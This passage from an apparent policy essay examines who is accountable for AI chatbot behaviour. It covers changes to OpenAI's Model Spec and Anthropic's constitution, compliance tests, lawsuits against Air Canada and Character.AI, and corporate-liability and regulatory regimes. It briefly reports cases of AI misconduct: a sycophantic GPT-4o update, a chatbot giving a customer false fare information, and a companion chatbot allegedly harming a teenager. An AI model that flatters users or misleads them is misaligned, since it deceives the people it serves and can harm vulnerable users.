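If someone asks a model to free up space on a laptop, the model should still prefer moving files to the trash over erasing them, but the user can now clearly tell it to erase everything and not report back. According to Claude Opus, which Mowshowitz consulted, the change had no practical effect given what users could already do, but he was still sorry to see it. The same version of the Spec contains a root-level rule that the model should treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

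An outsider can therefore learn exactly what OpenAI changed and when, and can argue about whether it matters, but the reason for the change is harder to find. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains the whole rewrite by saying that its models take more consequential actions and need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. That is a reason to care more about side effects, so it does not explain why this rule moved down.

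The change has several plausible explanations. Staff may have been tidying up a rule that users could already get around by giving permission. Product teams may have complained that the model kept asking for confirmation. Or the drafters may have thought that the other root-level rule covered the worst cases. The changelog entry doesn't show who at OpenAI proposed the change, which people approved it, or whether anyone on the safety staff objected.

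Anthropic's biggest documented change to its constitution was to replace the whole text. The first version, from May 2023, was a list of instructions. One was to choose the response that most supported freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood, which was adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Phrasing the instruction as a comparison makes sense because a model used the list to choose between answers, much as an AI rater does.

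The 2026 constitution is meant to give Claude "good judgment" and "ethical character" instead. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as a thorough explanation of Anthropic's intentions and the reasons behind them. Anthropic made the change because Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to situations they didn't mention, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026).

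This is a clearer reason than OpenAI gave for moving its rule, and an outsider could test it by checking whether newer Claude models handle unfamiliar cases better. But replacing a whole document makes individual decisions harder to trace. If an instruction from 2023 has no obvious counterpart in 2026, the authors may have rejected it, absorbed it into a broader principle or forgotten it. The credits list who wrote the new text but not who decided to retire the old one.

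### What OpenAI did with the public's views

In 2025 OpenAI asked members of the public how its models should behave and compared their answers with the Spec. It described this experiment in *Collective alignment* (2025).

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people across 19 countries, all of whom could read English. About a third lived in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 questions on which people might reasonably disagree, each with four possible answers. One answer came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent a range of opinions. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices without reading the Spec.

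OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If agreement means putting a pair of answers in the same order, which seems likely, participants and the model agreed on about five of the six pairs that four answers make, while a model that ranked at random would agree on three. That is a good result, but it may be weak evidence about the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so that training, rather than the Spec's text, may explain the agreement. The Spec is also vague enough that a different model might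 apply it differently.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed edits and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

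OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside. In its summary of the September 2025 Spec, OpenAI credits public input for "several other improvements". LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that some of the edits concerned political content. OpenAI did not adopt proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular people.

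The company had sensible reasons to be careful. Participants considered each question separately, so someone who saw no harm in a single persuasive political message was not asked about millions of them. People who approved of erotica had not considered child safety.

But the process gave the public a say only on questions OpenAI had chosen, and only through reviewers OpenAI had chosen. The company warned that changes were less likely the higher a rule was in its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that nobody can override. It did not ask the participants whether the final edits matched what they had meant.

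OpenAI lists four main contributors to the experiment and thanks 29 other people, including Altman and Jain. The list shows who ran the experiment but not who turned down the proposal on erotica, and the people thanked did not necessarily approve anything.

### Telling a fault from a policy

OpenAI says that a public document helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan. If it first asks the user to justify selling tobacco, it has made a mistake. Without the Spec, the user might reasonably assume that OpenAI had told the model to lecture people.

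Meta hadn't published its standards, so when Reuters found the passage on race in them, outsiders couldn't tell whether Meta considered it an error. If Meta had published the standards, people could have objected before a chatbot followed them, and the company would have found it harder to say later that they were never its policy.

A published document is still an imperfect standard for judging a model's behavior. A violation may only mean that training has not caught up with the text. After the October 2026 rewrite, the company was still exploring new training methods to get its models to internalize the principles, according to 凤凰网. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model something contrary to the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug but may fix it by changing either the model or the Spec. If it changes the Spec, behavior that used to be a violation becomes policy. Readers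 can detect such changes by comparing the dated versions.

The document can also become less useful for judging some behavior. In October 2026 OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style, so someone who thinks ChatGPT has become cold now has less text to cite. Mowshowitz objected that the retired guidance included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he did not consider matters of style.

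Mowshowitz also criticized many of the Spec's new examples because several considerations all pointed to the same answer. OpenAI says it aims to choose examples close to a difficult boundary. If he is right, the Spec will be clearest in cases where few people needed guidance.

Measuring how often models follow these documents takes many tests. Guo and Wolfe scored GPT-5 Thinking at 89% and two newer models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 84% and 87%. With only 596 prompts, chance could easily account for the two-point difference between the thinking models, so the results show neither a decline nor further progress. Scores had improved since GPT-4o partly because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the rules.

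The study covered only text, leaving out images and tasks in which a model takes actions, such as those governed by the rule on side effects. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, so an OpenAI model judged itself and other OpenAI models. The researchers checked the grading notes against answers that people had labeled, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

SpecEval, an independent 2025 study, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own documents and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. It used each developer's models as judges, on the reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's document when another of the company's models does the grading.

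Anthropic has promised to be open about the ways Claude departs from the constitution, for instance in the reports it publishes with its models. That would help outsiders, although Anthropic would choose which departures to look for. The results of a test of "good judgment" would also depend heavily on who assessed the answers.

### What stays out of sight

OpenAI says the Spec does not cover every detail of training or "every internal policy distinction". It also describes the model, not the whole product, which includes features such as memory and monitoring. Readers therefore won't learn from it how much a user's thumbs-up counts in training, or how a rater must handle a question about cardiology.

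Published behavior documents also don't show users a developer's system prompt. In one of Guo and Wolfe's test cases, a developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, no matter what, and a user asks for three haiku to choose from. Under the Spec, the model should write only one, because the developer's instruction ranks higher. To a user who cannot see that instruction, this looks like a mistake, and even a perfect set of public rules would not help the user tell whether it was one.

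In October 2026, WIRED reported on the hidden instructions of the help chatbot for WhatsApp, which Meta owns. WhatsApp's customers could not have learned those instructions from any document that OpenAI or Anthropic publishes. Anthropic publishes some of its own system prompts, including the one for Claude Opus 4.5, and so does xAI. But a company that builds a chatbot on another company's model decides for itself whether to disclose its instructions.

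OpenAI sometimes describes a change to a prompt without publishing the new wording. On January 22, 2026, it announced in its release notes that it had updated a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, but readers could not have learned from the Spec how the prompt had changed.

Some settings affect a model's answers without involving any written rule. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question in two of its modes. It accidentally did the same in a third mode, for people who wanted the most careful answers, and restored the time on February 4. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, but the disclosure doesn't name anyone or explain why the correction took more than three weeks.

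Large customers may also want different behavior. In September 2026 the Pentagon reportedly asked for an OpenAI system with fewer refusals. The request does not mean OpenAI agreed, but a decision about behavior made in response to one could bypass the public document. OpenAI could rewrite the Spec for everyone, which people would notice. It could also write a special system prompt, remove a filter outside the model or train a separate version, any of which might leave the public text unchanged.

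Anthropic says that its constitution covers only its mainline, general-access models and that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it. The company promises to keep evaluating how to make those models meet the constitution's core objectives. The preface does not specify which models these are, which parts of the constitution they depart from or who approves the exceptions.

It may be reasonable to train a model differently for biologists who study dangerous viruses, for example. But an outsider would most want to know who decided on exceptions like this, because a specialized model may affect people who aren't its customers and may never know it exists.

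Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. This commitment is useful because, if a leaked set of rater guidelines contradicted the constitution, Anthropic could hardly defend the guidelines as its real policy. Until something leaks, though, only people inside the company can check whether the other guidance is consistent.

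### Do named authors make anyone responsible?

Meta's standards came with a list of the departments that approved them, but the public didn't learn who wrote them. Anthropic has named the people who wrote its own standards but not those who approved them.

Naming the writers of behavior documents lets critics know whom to ask about a passage and gives the writers a reason to be careful. Carlsmith, for example, gave a talk about these documents at Yale Law School in March 2026 and took questions. Taking questions is closer to accountability as Bovens defines it than publishing an unsigned post on a company's website.

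In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) told an audience of law students that he was "speaking only for myself and not for my employer". Employees often say this, and it's usually fair, but it meant that the students could question someone who had helped write the rules without getting an answer that committed Anthropic to anything. If they disliked a passage, Carlsmith could explain the thinking behind it, but they wouldn't learn whether the company would change it.

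Naming writers can also draw attention to their personal beliefs and away from the company's decision to use their work. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, introduced readers of the Washington Free Beacon to the ethicists "shaping Claude's conscience", under a headline about what one of them believes. People who write moral guidance for a widely used model should expect questions about their own views. But a philosopher's belief that morality is not objective has no effect on Claude until Anthropic decides to adopt the text and train a model on it.

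Two of the constitution's five named authors helped found Anthropic and presumably have a say in what it adopts, so naming them does not simply protect the executives from responsibility. The credits describe what these people contributed to the text, not their part in approving it. Kaplan would be listed in the same place whether he approved the constitution, argued against parts of it or only commented on drafts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is not a named author, though it is hard to believe that the company adopted its "final authority" on Claude without his agreement.

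OpenAI's approach carries the opposite risk, that no individual has to defend the Spec. Dozens of people wrote it and an unnamed group approved it, so no one person is likely to become a scapegoat for it. A journalist who wants to know why the rule on side effects moved down three levels can ask only the company.

Askell wrote most of the text, so it is fair to ask her why a passage says what it does. It makes little sense to blame her if engineers trained Claude badly on that passage, a product team wrote a prompt that undercut it, or an executive exempted a specialized model from it. Other people make those decisions, and most of them are not publicly named.

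## Whom the law holds responsible

A court can usually hold a company liable for harm caused by its chatbot without finding out who wrote the rule, rated the answers or approved the launch. This helps the injured person, who rarely needs the names that companies don't disclose, but it also means the company can pay without the public learning who made the decision.

### Suing the company

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow travelers to claim the discount after the trip. Moffatt applied after flying, and Air Canada refused the discount.

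British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

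Rivers did not have to ask who had supplied the chatbot, written its instructions or tested it, and Air Canada offered no information about how it worked. The airline also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that any evidence it had would not have helped its case. In a bigger lawsuit, a court might make a similar assumption about a company that has no record of its testing.

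Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, where the two men had previously built chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. Judges take a plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling shows what a family may try to prove but doesn't establish what happened.

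Google and the founders complained that Garcia had lumped the defendants together without explaining who did what. The judge ruled that a plaintiff may group defendants when alleging that all of them were responsible, and that the complaint, "though not a model of clarity", gave them enough notice. This matters for anyone suing an AI company, because the defendants usually hold the records that would show each one's role.

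The judge also treated the app as a product, at least where Garcia's claims concerned its design. Garcia said the app did not check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and had no way to exclude indecent material. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that anyone was careless or identify which engineer made the mistake. One critic, John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that courts know too little to impose liability without fault, and that doing so could discourage systems that do more good than harm.

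Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and specialized computing services without which the app could not have existed. The judge ruled that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component. Google could also be liable for knowingly helping Character Technologies, because its own researchers had studied the dangers of the model that Garcia said the app was based on. A supplier's internal warnings can therefore be used as evidence against it.

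The defendants mainly argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. The judge was not ready to accept this. She relied on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in an earlier case, about whether any human being has chosen a message if a company leaves the choice to a language model. If AI companies insist that nobody chose a chatbot's words, they will find it harder to claim those words as their own protected speech.

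The founders were the hardest to bring before a Florida court. Garcia alleged that they had personally coded much of the model and directed the staff, but she had to show that they had dominated the company so completely that it had no real independent existence, and that they had used it for an improper purpose. The judge left the question open and gave her time to look for evidence.

No jury considered what part the founders or Google had played. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Google had rehired both founders by then (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*,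 2026).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and attributed its troubles partly to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). When a company cannot pay, holding it liable is a poor substitute for holding the people who ran it liable. Anyone with an unpaid claim against Character.AI must now compete with its other creditors.

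### What a company knows

Moffatt and Garcia did not have to find an employee at fault. Vicarious liability, the older way to hold a company responsible, does require one, because it makes a company answer for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. It usually does not cover independent contractors, so a company might escape vicarious liability for a careless rater whom a vendor employs. The company could still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing the vendor or releasing the model.

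American criminal law has a version of this rule called respondeat superior, which also requires that the employee acted at least partly to benefit the company. Prosecutors must normally prove that at least one employee committed every part of the crime, including the required state of mind. This is a problem when different employees know different facts, as Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) explain in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*. To adapt their example, suppose an employee of an AI company assures a government agency that contractors never see users' names. An engineer at the same company knows that the filter sometimes misses names but doesn't know about the assurance. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has knowingly lied.

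The disputed doctrine of collective knowledge treats a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, gave a teller several checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank failed to file the reports that the law required for cash withdrawals of that size.

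The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and the two former head tellers on trial with it. On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction amounted to convicting it for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the conviction because it thought the instruction was necessary. Large companies divide knowledge among their staff, it reasoned, and could otherwise plead ignorance of almost anything.

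The bank's crime also required intent, and on that point the case supports the doctrine less than it seems to. The jury could find intent if one employee had willfully broken the law, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to it. The appeals court pointed to testimony that one head teller had deliberately failed to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues therefore read the decision as an ordinary application of respondeat superior. That reading is a little awkward because the jury had acquitted the same head teller of helping the bank break the law.

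Lawyers disagree about how much of the doctrine survives. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article in the University of Chicago's law review, describes it as widely adopted but sparingly used. Nyquist and colleagues, who work for a firm that represents companies, think it has a limited role "if any", especially in crimes that require intent. These views are closer than they sound, because many courts will add up what employees knew, but few will find a guilty mind by combining innocent pieces of knowledge.

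US prosecutors are also losing interest in the idea. In December 2025, senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they also had enough evidence to charge an individual. Among AI companies, this policy would favor those whose decisions are scattered across the most people. However, courts are reluctant to protect companies that separate information on purpose. An outsider would struggle to tell deliberate separation from the ordinary habit of not showing rater guidelines to the lawyers.

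In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) proposes a different test, based on how a company manages information and what comparable companies would have concluded from the same facts. This test seems better suited to AI companies. A court could ask whether other developers, with the same user complaints and tester doubts, would have realized that their model was harming people.

### Executives who should have prevented it

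In some industries, American law can hold an executive responsible for a violation he did not know about. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 stores. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration warned him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse. When they returned in 1972, the problem had improved but not gone away, and prosecutors charged Park personally.

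Park said that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive. He conceded that largely the same people ran sanitation in both cities. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Executives with enough authority have a duty to look for violations, fix them and set up measures to prevent them. They can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to do so.

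Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a prosecutor has to show who had the power to prevent a violation but need not reconstruct who decided what. This avoids the problem of many hands. Penalties can include jail. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although the government had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

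Park's case resembles some cases at AI companies. At Meta, the Wall Street Journal's April 2025 report on sexual conversations with minors could be compared to the letter about Philadelphia, since the passages on children stayed in the rulebook until August. But the comparison has no legal force by itself. The doctrine applies to food, drugs and a few other areas where legislators have made violations a crime without requiring guilty knowledge. Congress has passed no such law for chatbots, and the attorneys general who have sued AI companies rely mostly on consumer protection law.

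### Britain's regime for bankers

After the 2008 financial crisis, British lawmakers found that senior bankers could escape blame by saying that decisions were collective or that nobody had told them what was happening. The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, requires banks to divide responsibility among their senior managers in advance. It now also covers insurers and most other financial firms.

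Regulators must approve each person who takes a senior role. The firm submits a statement of responsibilities for each of them, and larger firms also keep a map of how the statements fit together. Regulators list certain responsibilities that a firm must assign to someone, so a gap should be visible in these documents before it causes harm.

The statement matters because of the "duty of responsibility". A regulator can penalize a senior manager if:

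- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened; and
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

The regulator has to prove all of this. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime started.

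Penalties have been rare. In the two best-known cases from the first seven years, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 in 2023. They brought both cases under separate conduct rules, so neither tested the duty of responsibility.

The TSB case is the closer parallel to AI. In 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. TSB had outsourced the work to a sister company that relied on dozens of subcontractors. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, found that Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the supplier was ready. He remained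 responsible even though the work was outsourced, because overseeing the supplier was his job. No executive at Google has an equivalent public duty to oversee the vendors that set five-minute time limits for raters.

The regime's effect on behavior is hard to judge. In an evaluation that the PRA published in 2020, most of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved conduct, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator so. The shortage of fines could mean that managers are taking more care, or that regulators find it too hard to prove what a reasonable manager would have done. Banks also changed in many other ways after the crisis, and no comparable group of British banks stayed outside the regime.

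### What would carry over to AI companies

An AI company could easily write statements of responsibilities. One executive might answer for the behavior specification, another for rater guidelines and vendors, and a third for the decision to launch. With such statements in place, the executive responsible for the launch at OpenAI in April 2025 would have had to explain why there was no test for sycophancy, and X's safety staff would have known whom to call at xAI about Grok's image tools.

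The duty of responsibility would be harder to apply to AI companies. It applies only when a firm has broken a rule, and few rules govern what a chatbot says in ordinary use. If it is legal to sell a chatbot that calls a dull first chapter "gripping", the executive in charge has no violation to prevent. Banks also need permission to operate, which gives their regulator a say in who runs them, whereas anyone may run an AI company.

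Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation of this kind assumes the people in charge can foresee and control risks. But the developer of an AI system does not know how people will use it, and the business that uses it may not know its weaknesses, so no company in the chain has all the information. Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the regulated business, but also give its suppliers duties that reflect their contribution, knowledge and control.

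The unpredictability of a model's behavior is a more serious problem for a bank that buys the model than for the company that made it. OpenAI could not have predicted everything GPT-4o would say, but a duty to take reasonable steps does not require prediction, and OpenAI could have tested for a fault that its own rulebook described. The argument that behavior was unpredictable is stronger for AI agents, which choose their own means of reaching a goal and may do something that no reasonable test would have revealed.

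### Duties written for AI

The European Union's AI Act divides duties among companies rather than people. Its heaviest requirements concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Under Article 25, another business becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

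If the firm with the writing-coach app starts selling it to schools to grade pupils, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties of that role. The company that supplied the original system must cooperate and share the information the firm needs, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. Providers also need written agreements with suppliers of tools, components and services, which might include a contractor that supplies ratings.

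A provider of a high-risk AI system must have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. This is the nearest thing in the Act to a statement of responsibilities, though the company does not have to publish it or seek approval for the people in it. The requirement is not yet in force because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 25, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

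Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. For the most advanced models, signatories promise to define who is responsible for managing "systemic" risks at every level of the organization. The code describes one way to do this:

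- A board committee or independent body oversees the work.
- Executives in charge of research or products own the risks their work creates.
- Another executive, who does not run those businesses, monitors and supports them.
- Somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the system works.

Putting a separate executive in charge of monitoring partly addresses the problem Vaughan found at NASA, where reviewers depended on the teams they reviewed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this commitment. Meta refused to sign.

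The commitment covers systemic risks, chiefly biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. A flattering model might fall under large-scale manipulation if it distorted enough people's beliefs, but a model that gives bad literary advice would not.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower still. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but need not name anyone. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

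SB 53 makes it harder for directors and officers of large developers to claim they weren't told about dangers. These companies must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must send summaries of the reports to directors and officers every quarter.

New York came closer to requiring developers to name a responsible person. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, said a developer's safety protocol had to "designate senior personnel" responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and developers will instead describe their internal governance. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives an oversight role to the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks' top executives to sign an annual statement about cybersecurity.

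| Rules | Who must be responsible | Everyday chatbot behavior? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Managers and staff, under an internal framework | Only in high-risk uses | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Suggested committees and executives | Mostly not | Voluntary, in use since 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody by name; the company describes its process | No | In force |
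| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody by name; the company describes its process | No | Begins January 2027 |
| Britain's Senior Managers Regime | Named people whom regulators approve | Only at financial firms, if it breaks their rules | In force, under reform |

Other rules do apply to ordinary conversations. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit the vulnerabilities of children, in ways likely to cause significant harm. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. These rules come closest to covering the conduct at Meta and Character.AI, but they too put the duty on the company and let it decide who does the work.

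AI laws therefore require the most detail about internal responsibility where disaster is possible, and the least for chatbots that millions of people use every day. This is defensible, because a company can correct a flattering model in a week but cannot undo an epidemic. Still, nearly all the known failures at Meta, xAI and OpenAI that hurt ordinary users happened in everyday use.

### Making companies say who decided

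Regulators can sometimes find out who made a decision even if no law required the company to put anyone in charge. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, make money from engagement, and "develop and approve characters".

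The last item covers much of what Senator Hawley had asked Meta a month earlier, and companies must answer the FTC. But the commission sent these orders for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It usually keeps companies' confidential answers out of its reports, so the public may never find out who approved a flirtatious character, even if the FTC does.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding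 AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

Testimony is better suited than documents to tracing a decision. An official can ask a witness what "we decided" means, who was present and whether anyone objected, then put the same questions to the next witness. The official also chooses the questions, whereas the company chooses them when it writes its own post-mortem.

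The FTC's powers limit it to looking for unfair or deceptive practices, though, so its lawyers will probably focus on differences between what a company told the public and what it did. A published behavior document could become evidence in such a case if the company presented it as a description of how the model behaves. That would give the Model Spec and Claude's constitution more force, but it would also give companies a reason to write such documents more vaguely.

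### Would personal liability make things worse?

People who dislike personal liability make two main complaints: that it produces scapegoats, and that it produces paperwork.

The risk that a company will name a scapegoat depends on when it chooses the responsible person. If it chooses after a failure, it has a strong reason to pick someone dispensable, and xAI's unnamed employees may have been convenient in this way. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the company chooses beforehand and the regulator can reject a candidate who lacks the experience for the job, so it would be hard to pass off a rater or a new engineer as head of launches. The company could still give a senior person responsibility for something the chief executive really controls. If Zuckerberg settled the question of parental controls at Meta, as staff messages suggest, a statement naming the head of child safety as responsible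 would have been worse than no statement.

The British government and its regulators want to halve the burden of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The first reforms took effect in April 2026. They include changes to statements of responsibilities, criminal record checks, references and a public directory of staff, according to the *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's other main financial regulator. Much of the burden therefore comes from vetting thousands of people, which an AI company would not have to copy. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) reports a widespread wish to streamline the regime "without undermining its benefits", so firms under the regime do not seem to want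 it abolished.

Personal liability can also make people less candid. If an OpenAI executive had faced a personal fine for launching the GPT-4o update, a lawyer might well have cut the testers' doubts from the company's post-mortem. People who expect to defend themselves may also record every approval and omit their doubts, leaving a long file that would be useless for finding out what went wrong.

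How much a written warning endangers an executive depends on the legal standard. Under the rule in *Park*, a careful executive can still be guilty unless they were powerless to prevent the violation, so the warning is mainly a legal risk. Under a duty to take reasonable steps, the same warning can help an executive who acted on it. That gives an honest manager some reason to record objections and how they were handled, though a manager who means to ignore an objection would still prefer not to receive it in writing.

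The British standard therefore looks better suited to AI, provided that it applies to a few senior people and to things they can control. For example, an executive can make sure that staff test a model for flattery before launch, even though nobody can promise that it will never flatter a user. If the staff don't run those tests, it is fair to ask the executive to explain why.

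## Proposals to disclose who decided what

An executive who has to explain a missing test needs a record of what the staff decided, and so do the people questioning the executive. Researchers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed several kinds of disclosure that could provide this record. Most would reveal the rules or how they changed, fewer would reveal who approved them, and hardly any would reveal who objected.

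### The rules themselves

In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that AI companies publish documents like OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, whether by law, by industry standard or by choice. They disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, but agreed that the public knew too little about what AI companies were building.

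Users could then tell whether a behavior was intended, and outsiders could find problems, much as programmers find flaws in published code. Kokotajlo and Ball gave most weight to a third reason, that people have a democratic right to know what principles companies train AI to follow as it spreads through the economy and government.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already published early versions, so the proposal mattered most for their competitors. As of December 2026, publication is still voluntary. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to a requirement. Companies that follow its safety chapter tell the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, what principles their most advanced models should follow, how the models should rank conflicting instructions and what the system prompt says. But this information goes to the regulator rather than the public, and Meta hasn't signed the code.

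Publishing a rule can help people evade it. If a company announces that its model will discuss dangerous drugs with anyone who claims to be a nurse, many people will falsely claim to be nurses. But people can also discover such a rule by asking the model a few questions, and a safeguard that fails once people know about it was already weak. The company can publish the rule and withhold the details that make evasion easy, such as the phrases that trigger a filter.

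A company can also show different things to different people. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, part of a much more ambitious scheme involving a deal between the United States and China, discusses who should see an AI project's secrets and experiments, and after how long a delay. Similarly, a company could show its filter details to a regulator immediately and to the public once they are out of date.

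### What changed, and why

A public rulebook is less useful if the company can change it without readers noticing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens with safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Zhu compared successive versions commitment by commitment and checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the company's own account of the revision.

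Companies had published some account of eight of the revisions Zhu traced. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to such things as what a commitment covered, whom it bound or how strictly. The companies did not identify 64% of these changes in their accounts, but for a little over half of the unidentified changes they did mention the type of commitment involved. If those mentions count as disclosure, 30% of the changes were missing.

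The accounts also failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration in research and development. The new version dropped the number, but the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".
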